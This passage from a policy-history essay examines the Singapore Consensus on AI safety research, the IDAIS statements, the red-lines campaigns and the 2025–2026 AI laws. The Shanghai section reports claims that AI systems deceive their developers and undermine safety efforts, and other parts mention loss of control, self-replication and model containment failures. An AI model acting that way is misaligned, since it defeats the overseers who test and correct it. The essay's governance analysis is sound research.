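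A defender of the Singapore text could answer that those measures are missing because a research agenda lists what researchers still have to find out, and keeping a register requires no scientific discovery. That explains much of the table, since most demands that became research problems needed tools that did not exist or did not work well enough. The explanation is weaker for licensing, whose feasibility critics had seriously questioned, and for whistleblowers, a subject in which Beri and Baker later found plenty to study. Both subjects need policy research, which the scope clause excludes.

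Casper and colleagues also distinguish limits on what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register, document and report. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a limit but is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because reports supply the missing evidence. By that standard, it might have been reasonable to postpone a licence until the tools on the Singapore list were available, but a register should not have been postponed. Song and colleagues do cite the paper, to support a remark that risk-analysis techniques from other industries are still uncommon in AI.

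## Binding demands and a revised research agenda, July 2025 to December 2026

The fourth IDAIS dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, produced a new set of demands for binding rules eleven weeks after the Singapore Consensus came out. Bengio, Russell, Xue, Zhang and Tegmark, five of the eight members of the Consensus's planning committee, signed the demands. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including Hinton and Yao but not the other three committee members, Song, Maharaj and Ong.

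### Safety assurance and verifiable red lines in Shanghai

The participants mainly discussed deception, meaning AI systems that mislead the people who build and test them. They emphasised in their statement that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, pointed out that much of the statement repeated earlier IDAIS texts, but that the earlier texts had mostly placed such risks in the future.

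The signatories asked for three things:

- *Safety assurance*: governments should require developers of advanced models to evaluate them rigorously, let testers attack them in search of weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release.
- *Global verifiable red lines*: states should agree on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- *Safe-by-design research*: scientists should look for ways to build systems that are safe from the start, so that developers need not add safety afterwards.

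The first two are governance demands and the third is a research agenda, so these scientists put both in one document, as they had in 2023 and 2024.

Most of the Beijing red lines forbid abilities, whereas the later Shanghai lines concern what a system does. The Shanghai lines give a regulator less warning, but a ban on an ability would also prohibit products that people want. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them has most of the skills it would need to attack the bank.

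Some of the research on verifying red lines had already begun. In the same week, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the dialogue's hosts, released a risk-management framework written with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, strategic deception and several other dangers. A companion technical report tests 18 leading models against them. Researchers can define and test such limits on their own, but only a government can require a developer to stop when its model fails.

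China was meanwhile relying on a set of voluntary safety commitments. By the time the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, the day after the dialogue ended, 22 Chinese companies had signed them, up from 17 the previous December. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, promotes the commitments and had collected 43 examples of how companies carry them out. Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company was doing. Two people from CAICT also signed the Shanghai demand for compulsory safety assurance, so they evidently thought voluntary and compulsory measures were compatible.

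The scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. A few days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the conference by saying people should always control AI, and announced plans for a global AI cooperation organisation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as wanting a widely accepted global framework "as soon as possible". The conference also released an action plan that supports shared safety testing and emergency response, but Concordia AI could not find any government body responsible for implementing it.

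### A deadline at the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025 the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a much broader appeal at the UN General Assembly, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025). It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational by then, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

Six of the eight Singapore committee members signed: Song and the five from Shanghai. So did Hinton, Yao, Hadfield and Mindermann. Other signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047. The list has since grown to more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations, including the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

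The signatories did not say where the lines should be. The organisers wanted scientists and diplomats to settle that together, which probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also meant that no government could start complying. The organisers' FAQ gives examples of lines that would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and of others that would prohibit developing certain systems, such as an AI that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose control of it.

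Even the examples leave a lot to argue about. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws so fast that defenders systematically fall behind. By 2026, AI systems were finding such flaws in every major operating system. Whether anyone has crossed this line depends on how fast defenders work and what counts as an uncontrolled release, and no institution has the authority to decide.

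The organisers return to licensing in their answers. They expect a treaty to harmonise the rules, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems and impose severe penalties, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. They caution that these answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Bengio, Russell and the others supported the campaign, but their support does not show that they demanded licences again in September 2025, as its organisers did.

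With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement. The organisers' plan was less ambitious than their appeal. It proposed that by the end of the year the General Assembly might pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might announce that they were starting them. Even if either had happened, an enforceable agreement would have come later.

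The organisers have still made some progress. Within six months they had spoken to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children. They see this as a sign that views on what is unacceptable may be converging. This is fairly weak evidence, because people can agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks are dangerous and still disagree about which models to forbid.

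Diplomatic events also kept roughly to the schedule they had hoped for. A United Nations speaker said in July 2026 that the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance had just taken place in Geneva. But on 24 September, a year after the launch, the two organisations that manage the Global Call were still appealing to governments. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with AI Safety Connect, they urged states to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. This demand is close to the first of the Beijing red lines.

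By then, world leaders at the General Assembly had called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but thought the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in which Bengio, Hinton, Russell and many others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at any intellectual work. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

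This is the most drastic demand any of these scientists have made jointly since 2023. The licensing scheme in the *Science* paper would have let a regulator approve one company's system and refuse another's, whereas a prohibition stops every company, however good its safety case. The prohibition is presumably one of the "extreme governance measures" that Bengio and his co-authors had mentioned in *Science*.

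The first condition makes research essential, because only research could produce the scientific consensus needed to lift the ban. But the signatories did not say who would declare a consensus or how many experts could dissent. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report recorded disagreement among its experts about whether loss of control was likely at all, so a strict standard might keep the ban in place for decades. Research alone would not satisfy the second condition, because a safe superintelligence could still put most people out of work, and they might reasonably vote against it.

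A ban also needs a definition that a regulator can apply before the forbidden system exists. A government would probably have to stop developers earlier, at a threshold of capability or computing power, which would raise the same measurement problems as any other red line.

### The evidence report and a missing kind of document

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues published the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, again without policy recommendations. The report covered what AI could do, what harm it might cause, how companies manage the risks, and what could make society more resilient. According to the organisers of the Global Call, it also recognised red lines as an emerging concept in governance. Bengio, who chaired the report, had signed a demand for red lines in September 2025, but the report described them neutrally.

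Bengio seems to have found this separation unsatisfactory in at least one respect. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that he and another speaker, Nelson, saw a missing step between scientific evidence and legislation. They proposed that scientists set out policy options without telling governments which to choose.

A document could usefully compare options such as registration, licensing and mandatory safety cases by cost, speed and likely effect, and leave the choice to politicians. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the Singapore agenda contains such a comparison. The statements that do recommend measures are usually a few pages long and argue for one set of them. However, a list of options is never entirely neutral, since whoever writes it decides what to leave out.

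Broader coalitions were also asking for regulation. In The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), published in Chinese and dated 27 March, AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of state call on governments to govern AI urgently. They reject three common excuses for inaction, namely that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. Trade unions, teachers and religious groups have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its recent projects. One supporter's comment mentions the declaration's provisions on liability, which the Singapore agenda does not cover.

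### What survived in London

The fifth IDAIS dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. The signatories were now worried mainly about people misusing AI. They predicted that within a year, terrorists, criminals or lone individuals with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that used to require a state. They thought preparation had lagged so badly that some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

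The full statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in English and Chinese, contains no request for registration or safety cases and no mention of red lines, though several of its requests serve some of the same purposes.

| Demand in 2023–2024 | Nearest request in London |
|---|---|
| Registration of advanced models | Authorities get early access to systems that might greatly help someone make a biological weapon |
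| A safety case from the developer | Testing before release, once a model reaches a threshold of cyber capability |
| Approval before release | Delayed release where the threshold is met, under a legal compact |
| Red lines and thresholds set by governments | Cyber thresholds that governments and developers set together |
| Outside auditors | Leading AI countries build their own capacity to test models |

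The duty to test and delay is still a governance demand, since the signatories wanted it in a legal compact. It is weaker than the Venice demand because developers do not have to persuade anyone with their test results. A developer with poor tests may find no danger and release the model on time.

Without registration, a government also depends on the developer to find out that a model has reached the threshold. With a register, it would at least know that a large new model existed and could ask to see it. The London signatories partly address this dependence for biology. They want graded oversight, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so that developers don't make the important judgements alone.

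They also wanted developers to control who can use the most capable models. People who defend computer systems would get early access so they could fix flaws before a wider release, and other users might have to prove their identity. These controls don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The signatories thought it especially important to delay the release of these models because it cannot be reversed. For biological risks, they recommended filtering dangerous material out of the training data, though they said this would only buy time.

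Some of the strictest language applies to companies outside the AI industry that make DNA to order for laboratories. The signatories called for comprehensive and mandatory screening of these orders. A terrorist might use an AI model to learn which sequence to buy, but would still need a company willing to make it. Screening would therefore help even if the model's developer had broken every rule on AI, or if the model came from a country with no such rules.

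The whole statement shifts the focus from controlling models to protecting potential victims. The signatories said governments should urgently strengthen hospitals, power grids and water supplies against attack, replace old software, and invest in detecting epidemics. They compared a serious AI disaster with Chernobyl, which did lasting damage to public support for nuclear power even though later reactors are much safer. They wrote that countries should prepare "before capabilities emerge, rather than after".

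### A second Singapore Consensus

A month later, on 18–19 May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to revise the research agenda. All eight members of the original committee stayed on, and six joined them, including the committee's first industry representative, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Eight of the 14 members had signed the Shanghai statement or the Global Call since the first edition.

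In the new text, published in July, Bengio and colleagues kept assessment, development and control as areas and made societal resilience a fourth. They did so because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that attempts to prevent harm were not enough. The new area covers monitoring AI across the economy, responding to incidents, and building institutions for when many AI agents act on people's behalf.

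Software flaws show why prevention isn't enough. The writers report that new models had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, or to more than eleven times the earlier number. If a team that used to receive and fix 20 reports a month now receives 220 and works no faster, it will have 1,200 unfixed flaws after half a year, and attackers with a similar model can find them too. The model's developer can restrict access, but the writers estimate that open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so research on faster repairs helps regardless of who controls the models.

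### Research sorted for policymakers

A new chapter for officials, "Research Priorities by Policy Area", also rearranges the priorities by the problems a ministry might be dealing with.

| Policy area | Concern | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attackers may get ahead of defenders | Harder tests of hacking ability, faster repair of flaws |
| Biological and chemical security | Models might help novices make weapons | Uplift studies, data filters, screening of DNA orders |
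| Child safety and image-based abuse | Many systems lack safeguards, or people remove them | Shared data filters, removal of the ability to "undress" people in photos |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Chatbots can reinforce harmful beliefs | Real-world trials with gradual release, as for medicines |
| AI agents in the economy | Unreliable agents hold back adoption | Isolated environments, defences against hidden instructions |
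| Open-weight models | Nobody can recall a released model | Retraining a model for harm, as a test before release |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Companies use AI to supervise AI | Checks on the supervising systems, clear red lines |

This makes the agenda much easier for a government to use, and it also shows where research is not the main obstacle. On child safety, the agenda describes the science as comparatively mature. The main obstacles to protection are that companies haven't agreed on standards or adopted the available tools, and that users can remove safeguards. More research on detection methods would do little to protect children if providers don't install detectors. The agenda notes that some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards against producing fake nude images.

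Other entries assume that rules exist. Under loss of control, the agenda proposes secure infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses "regulatory thresholds". This would serve some of the purposes of registration, and it would cover systems used only inside a company, which a rule about public release would miss. Someone would still have to set the thresholds and require companies to connect to the infrastructure, and the agenda doesn't ask any government to do so.

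Although the text describes itself as "not a policy document", its executive summary argues more strongly for rules than anything in the first edition. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers adopt good practices. It also calls for robust standards and policy frameworks to accompany scientific progress.

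The claim about preventable incidents is more specific than the first edition's remark that technical solutions are not sufficient, and it is harder to reconcile with a research-first approach. If companies had the means to prevent an accident and did not use them, a law or the threat of a lawsuit might have helped sooner than a research grant. The second edition does not name an incentive or say who should be accountable to whom, so it is still a research agenda. But it now gives a reason for governments to do more than fund research.

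### Ten principles for AI agents

The second edition comes with a companion report on managing AI agents, which can take actions such as creating files, using websites and giving tasks to other agents. Some companies were deploying many more agents, but worries about reliability and security discouraged others. The report compares AI developers' practices with academic research and with governance frameworks in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and draws ten principles from them.

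| Stage | Principle | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | It can pay approved suppliers but cannot open staff files |
| | Traceable identity | The bank can see which agent made a payment and for whom |
| | Auditability | An accountant can reconstruct every payment from the records |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | The company tries it on old invoices before giving it money |
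| | Adversarial resilience | It ignores an instruction hidden in a fraudulent invoice |
| | Multi-agent stability | It does not get into an endless exchange with a supplier's agent |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | A monitor checks payments while the agent is working |
| | Interruptibility | Staff can stop it halfway through a batch |
| | Legibility | People can understand why it made a payment |
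| | Human oversight | A manager approves unusually large payments |

Several of these are old ideas from computer security and accounting, so companies already have tools for them. Others are much less mature. According to the paper, risks from groups of agents and from the suppliers of an agent's software were still subjects of research. A company could already follow the principle of least privilege but might not know how to show that its agent will stay stable among thousands of others.

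The companion report also separates research from policy less strictly. Its executive summary describes managing agents as "a key direction for technical and governance research". The principles are voluntary advice about how companies should behave, so they are closer to a code of practice than to a list of scientific problems. Since the developers supplied many of the practices, the list probably favours measures they already use or could adopt fairly cheaply.

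A weak point is how the writers assign responsibility. They divide it among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the cloud provider and the open-source projects that supply components because, as they rightly say, none of them can make an agent safe alone. But if the invoice agent pays a criminal, each can blame another. A liability law could settle who pays the victim, and a licensing law could name who must prove the agent safe before anyone uses it. In 2023 the Ditchley Park signatories had placed the duty to prove safety on developers.

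### Appeals after July 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Comments from Dawn Song and others appear with the statement. Like the 2023 demand that governments be ready to license future systems, the statement asks for a power to be prepared but not yet used. It covers both technical and governance tools, which the Singapore committee had treated separately.

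In October some of the scientists again made direct demands of governments and developers. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported on an open letter that Bengio and Hinton signed. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) linked the letter to recent cyber incidents that had exposed weaknesses in how companies test and contain their models.

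An international body with power over safety standards goes further than the one in the Shanghai statement, which was meant to coordinate. To enforce them, it would need states to give it inspectors and a way to punish companies or countries. It would cover the largest developers only if the United States and China both accepted it. The Global Call had faced the same obstacle all year.

The letter's other requests could take effect sooner. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the signatories want AI breaches to be made public. The Singapore writers had suggested only voluntary sharing. A duty to publish would no longer let companies choose to keep embarrassing breaches private, and would inform customers and rival developers as well as regulators.

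In *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, Kervin (2026) describes a more specific request, that developers deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking. This is easier to check than a safety case, because an inspector can look for a network connection without understanding how the model works. Developers could also comply without a scientific breakthrough. But realistic tests and many useful products need internet access, so companies would soon ask for exceptions. The rule would change little if companies could grant these themselves. If a regulator had to approve them, companies would need something close to a licence to connect such a model to the internet.

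## Political retreat or search for common ground: the evidence for each explanation

Within five months of publishing the Singapore Consensus, six of the eight people who planned it were again asking governments for binding rules. A lasting change of mind about regulation is therefore unlikely to explain why they left regulation out of the document. Five other explanations are worth testing, and each makes different predictions.

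| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| *Retreat*: the scientists dropped demands they thought they could not win | Demands fade from everything they sign after the setbacks, and return when politics improves |
| *Common ground*: they chose topics on which rivals could agree | They leave out whatever divides the participants, even if laws are passing elsewhere |
| *Division of labour*: they used different documents for different jobs | The same people make demands in other documents during the same months |
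| *Host and companies*: Singapore's government and the companies present set the limits | The text stays close to what they favour, and the scientists ask for more when they meet without them |
| *Science first*: they concluded that regulation needed better science | They advise governments to wait, and stop asking for rules that depend on poor tests |

The retreat and science-first explanations are claims about what the scientists believed, so they can be tested against the scientists' other statements. The remaining three explanations are mostly about how one document was written, and there is less evidence for them because it was drafted in private.

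### Timing

The veto in California, the end of the American reporting rule and the Paris summit all came in the seven months before the 2025 conference, which fits the retreat explanation. But scientists had begun withholding recommendations earlier. Singapore's 2023 conference produced questions instead of demands, and the International AI Safety Report withheld policy advice in May 2024, when California's bill was still pending. The new step in 2025 was to exclude policy even as a subject of research.

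The second edition is a better test of the retreat explanation because the politics had changed by then. Teo thought in May 2026 that momentum had begun to shift, and in June the US administration restricted some models in what one advocacy group called de facto licensing. If hostile politics had been the only reason for leaving policy out, Bengio and colleagues could have brought it back in July. They kept it "out of scope", though they added a call for stronger incentives and accountability. Revisions usually keep a document's scope, so this is only moderate evidence against retreat.

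### What the scientists did elsewhere

The scientists' conduct is stronger evidence against the retreat explanation. Bengio and Russell had signed a letter backing a California certification bill by the day after the Singapore text came out. Eleven weeks later, five committee members called in Shanghai for compulsory safety assurance.

Bengio was also helping to write regulation while the Singapore draft was circulating. From autumn 2024 to July 2025 he chaired one of the expert groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. That he worked on a research agenda without rules and on detailed rules in the same month is almost exactly what the division-of-labour explanation predicts.

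We know less about some of the others. Tegan Maharaj co-wrote the *Science* paper but signed neither the Shanghai statement nor the Global Call for red lines, and Luke Ong signed none of the three. Their records are compatible with any of the five explanations.

The scientists lowered their demands to support SB 1047 and the certification bill. That may have been a retreat, although it began before Newsom's veto, and campaigners often support a weak bill while asking for a strong one. If the scientists were retreating in this way, we would expect them to have made a modest request in Singapore, but they made none.

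### Wording and audience

Song and colleagues begin by arguing that a trusted ecosystem helps people embrace AI and gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". That phrase would have been out of place in the *Science* paper, which called for governments to be ready to halt development. It suits readers who hope AI will bring growth and worry that safety measures will reduce it, such as economic ministries and AI companies. The word "backlash" suits both groups, because a company may take it to mean strict laws while an official may think of angry voters.

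The phrase also resembles the host's language. At the 2025 conference, Teo described Singapore's approach as "enabling innovation while putting in place guardrails to manage risks". The host may have influenced the wording, but scientists who wanted ministers to keep reading also had reason to choose such words themselves. The phrase is about equally consistent with a search for common ground and with limits set by the host.

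In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues repeated it and put it in bold. They added that uncertainty about safety was holding back adoption, and that agreeing on research priorities often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They evidently thought they could reassure readers about innovation and call for accountability in the same document, so the reassuring tone of 2025 didn't require avoiding the subject of rules entirely.

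### What the participants said about their reasons

None of the eight committee members seems to have explained publicly why policy research was outside the scope. Russell and Mindermann are especially well placed to explain it, since both worked on the *Science* paper and the Singapore text, but neither seems to have discussed the difference between the two documents. Several others have made relevant comments.

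Bengio's position barely changed. In *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI*, an interview with Turner soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, he called technical solutions "part of the bigger political solution". He compared humanity to a driver on an unfamiliar mountain road in fog. The political answer is to slow down, and the technical one is to see through the fog and fit the car with safeguards. He also wanted treaties with China, supported by verification technology and based on a mutual interest in avoiding catastrophe. Bengio therefore treated mutual interest as a reason for binding agreements as well as for shared research.

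The best evidence of any member's thinking at the time is a talk by Bengio (2025), *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, dated four days before the conference. When asked how to convince the leading companies not to build AI agents, he answered that nobody could, because the companies' survival was at stake. He said that only regulation and governance could bring some wisdom, and that although the path was not encouraging, "we should keep pushing". He also repeated that developers need to show that their systems are trustworthy.

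This confirms half of the retreat explanation, since Bengio did think regulation was going badly, but he had not given up on it. The talk gives more support to a milder version of the explanation. Bengio thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop AI capabilities from growing, and he proposed research on AI without harmful intentions as a way for scientists to still change the outcome. Someone who believes that might reasonably spend more time on research while still wanting a law.

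Six months later, Bengio blamed the political shift on lobbying by technology companies. *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he cited a new American political action committee with over $100 million from Silicon Valley donors. He wanted regulations that make companies disclose their systems' capabilities, training data and risks. He conceded that regulators lacked the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, which is a common reason for putting science first. But he didn't suggest waiting until they had it, and wanted developers to be required to pay independent auditors or insurers to assess their products. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he still thought a technical solution alone would not be enough, because people could misuse even a safe method for political reasons.

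At the launch, Tegmark said he wanted to correct the impression of disagreement left by the Paris summit, which supports the common-ground explanation. He also told Davies that he hoped to see rules like those for biotechnology before the next summit in India, within a year. This suggests that any retreat from regulation was meant to be temporary.

Xue Lan came closest to describing common ground as a method. On 30 April 2026, he and Tegmark spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, where Senator Bernie Sanders asked Xue about the rivalry between the United States and China. Given that rivalry, Xue proposed looking for areas of mutual interest, such as safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, according to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International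 Governance. Only one of these examples is purely technical, so his idea of common ground is broader than the Singapore text's scope.

Xue also described a style of regulation that is nearly the opposite of science first. He said a government should act quickly, even if its rules have gaps, and update them later. It should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless the public is in clear danger. Someone with that view could be comfortable with a document that proposes no penalties. In a July interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), he said that society can't simply let AI companies push it along. He was speaking to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, so his praise there for China's rules is weak evidence of what he thinks of them.

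Dawn Song is the member whose record best fits science first. In 2024 she and 16 co-authors published an article on evidence-based AI policy. Casper and colleagues quote its call for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". On 31 July 2025, less than three months after the Singapore text, she and 19 co-authors published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which called for thoughtful policy based on evidence. But she had also signed the demand in *Science* for mandatory safety cases, and in September 2025 she signed the Global Call for enforceable red lines. Perhaps she thinks the evidence is already good enough for the worst risks. Or she may have signed texts she only partly agreed with, as people often do with long statements.

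Stephen Casper, who helped coordinate the writing, had argued against waiting for evidence before introducing reporting rules. He and his colleagues presented that argument at a major machine-learning conference in Singapore two days before the research meeting. Their paper thanks Song for discussions. Casper and Song had endorsed quite different views of how much evidence a law needs, yet they were able to work on the same list of research priorities. This evidence has nothing to do with China, and it is some of the strongest for the common-ground explanation.

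The organisers were the most explicit about putting science first. Josephine Teo spoke on the same February 2026 panel where Bengio asked for neutral lists of policy options. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026), she said that understanding safety must eventually lead to guardrails, often standards, regulations and laws. She warned that badly targeted requirements could give citizens "a false promise" of protection, but said Singapore wanted to move very quickly once it was clear what needed to be done.

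Teo's example was a law Singapore introduced in 2025 that obliges online services to remove harmful images after someone notifies them. So the host was willing to use binding rules when the harm was obvious and the remedy fairly simple. Teo also advised Southeast Asian governments to begin with dangers they already faced, because ministers might lose interest in a discussion that felt too theoretical. Licensing exceptionally capable future systems would have been a poor subject for that audience.

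*Strengthening global AI safety*, written by Singaporean officials, presents the research agenda as a beginning, "not as an endpoint". The officials hoped it would give countries a common language for coordinating research and regulation. Singapore's statements as host mostly support the view that starting with science was a search for common ground. But they are better evidence of why Singapore wanted a research agenda than of why Bengio or Russell agreed to write one.

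The companies' influence is harder to trace. The head of the Frontier Model Forum joined the steering committee in 2026, yet Bengio and colleagues added their criticism of developers' incentives to that year's edition. If company staff had kept rules out of the first edition, the 2026 text would probably have been milder still. Either the companies had less influence than their presence suggests, or they did not object to accountability as long as no one defined what it required.

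### How outsiders explained it

Outsiders have mostly written about such meetings in terms of common ground. Nine months before the Singapore conference, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that exchanges between scientists can make AI safety less political, and that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with uncertainty and scrutiny. One of its examples was the Beijing dialogue, whose participants had demanded registration and red lines, so scientists can call for rules and still calm a discussion. The article also warned that policymakers can co-opt or blame independent experts for political purposes.

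In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao calls AI safety one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible. According to an analysis from Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies, Beijing has consistently preferred technical engagement to "politicized discussions". If that is right, a technical agenda may have been easier for Chinese participants to support. But the analysis is about talks between governments, and Chinese scientists had already signed much more demanding texts in Beijing and Venice.

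### Were binding rules out of reach?

The political retreat explanation assumes that the scientists feared their governance demands would fail. Three sets of rules for the developers of the largest models show how far that fear was justified.

| Law | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
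| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; duties due to begin in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |

Many of the milder demands from 2023 were therefore achievable, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a kind of registration. The tougher ones did much worse, and none of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that clause out of the final law.

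Europe went furthest towards safety cases. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have to give the regulator a report on each of their most advanced models, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. The regulator doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

These laws also had powerful opponents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hemmadi reported that France, Germany and other European states had tried to scale back the AI Act, and that Canada's AI minister did not intend to reintroduce the previous government's AI law.

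So in April 2025 it was realistic to expect licensing to fail. But political retreat can't explain why the Singapore committee also left out two demands that were making progress. The EU had already made notification a legal duty, and an early version of SB 53 already protected whistleblowers. A committee saving its effort for rules it could win would have kept both demands.

### Praising research and postponing rules

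The strongest criticism of a research-only consensus is that it makes delay easy. Suppose a legislature is considering a law requiring companies to test their models for hacking ability. A company can reply that the tests are immature, which the Singapore text confirms. It offers to fund better tests, and the legislators decide to wait. Two years later the tests have improved, but the models have learned to recognise them, so the company can truthfully give the same answer.

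Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in older debates about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of delay, later regretted it and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

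Something similar may have happened to SB 1047. Transformer reported that calls for evidence-based policy rose suddenly during the debate over the bill, and that many of the people making them were critics of the bill. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* argues more broadly that people use demands for proof to hold off safety measures.

Waiting for evidence is especially risky when the evidence is lopsided. Companies publish what suits them, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A long run without accidents can also mislead people about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

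They also criticised the 2024 article that Song signed because its milestones were very easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. The Singapore priorities have a similar weakness. Song and colleagues list many specific problems but don't state how good a test must be before a government should rely on it in a law, so a government that wants to wait can always find an unsolved problem on the list.

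Defenders of the Singapore approach can reply that shared methods make later rules possible. Governments that would not agree on a law today may agree on how to measure an AI system's hacking ability. If an accident or an election changes the politics, they can write a law around a method that companies and rival countries already accept. The argument is stronger for treaties, because they depend on countries being able to verify compliance.

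The reply is much weaker for registers and incident reports, which can be introduced before methods improve. Casper and colleagues respond to companies' complaints about the burden of such duties by arguing that the leading developers have already promised to do most of the demanding parts. They also address the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people that stricter rules were needed. The laws in California and Europe show that legislators can introduce reporting duties while the science is unfinished.

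So far both sides are describing possibilities. No government seems to have cited the Singapore Consensus as a reason to postpone a law, and no law seems to depend on a method that came out of it. The Singapore Consensus could answer much of the criticism by attaching a rule to each important result, for example that companies must use a test of hacking ability once independent laboratories can reproduce its scores. The *Science* paper already proposed rules that take effect at capability milestones, and this would apply the same idea to research progress.

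### Explanations that can be true together

The division-of-labour and common-ground explanations are compatible. Having a separate document for research allowed the scientists to make demands in Shanghai, and to agree on the research without having to agree on those demands. Both explanations are also compatible with a host that preferred a technical subject, since a government can choose a conference's topic and scientists can accept the invitation because they find the topic useful.

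The retreat and science-first explanations are plausible only in mild forms. Bengio may well have put more effort into research because politics was going badly, but he kept asking for laws. Most of the committee probably believed that some rules needed better tools, as the *Science* paper had argued, but few concluded that governments should wait. The document also had eight planners and over a hundred contributors, who may have had different motives.

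A few private records would settle much of this:

- *The invitation to the planning committee*: if Singapore's officials had specified technical research from the start, the host set the limit before the scientists wrote a word.
- *The consultation draft and the comments on it*: these would show whether anyone asked for a policy chapter, and whether a company or a government objected.
- *The committee's early correspondence*: a message about what Washington or Beijing would tolerate would support common ground, while one about lost causes would support retreat.

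Interviews could partly replace these records. Luke Ong would be a good person to start with, because he works in Singapore and served on both committees.
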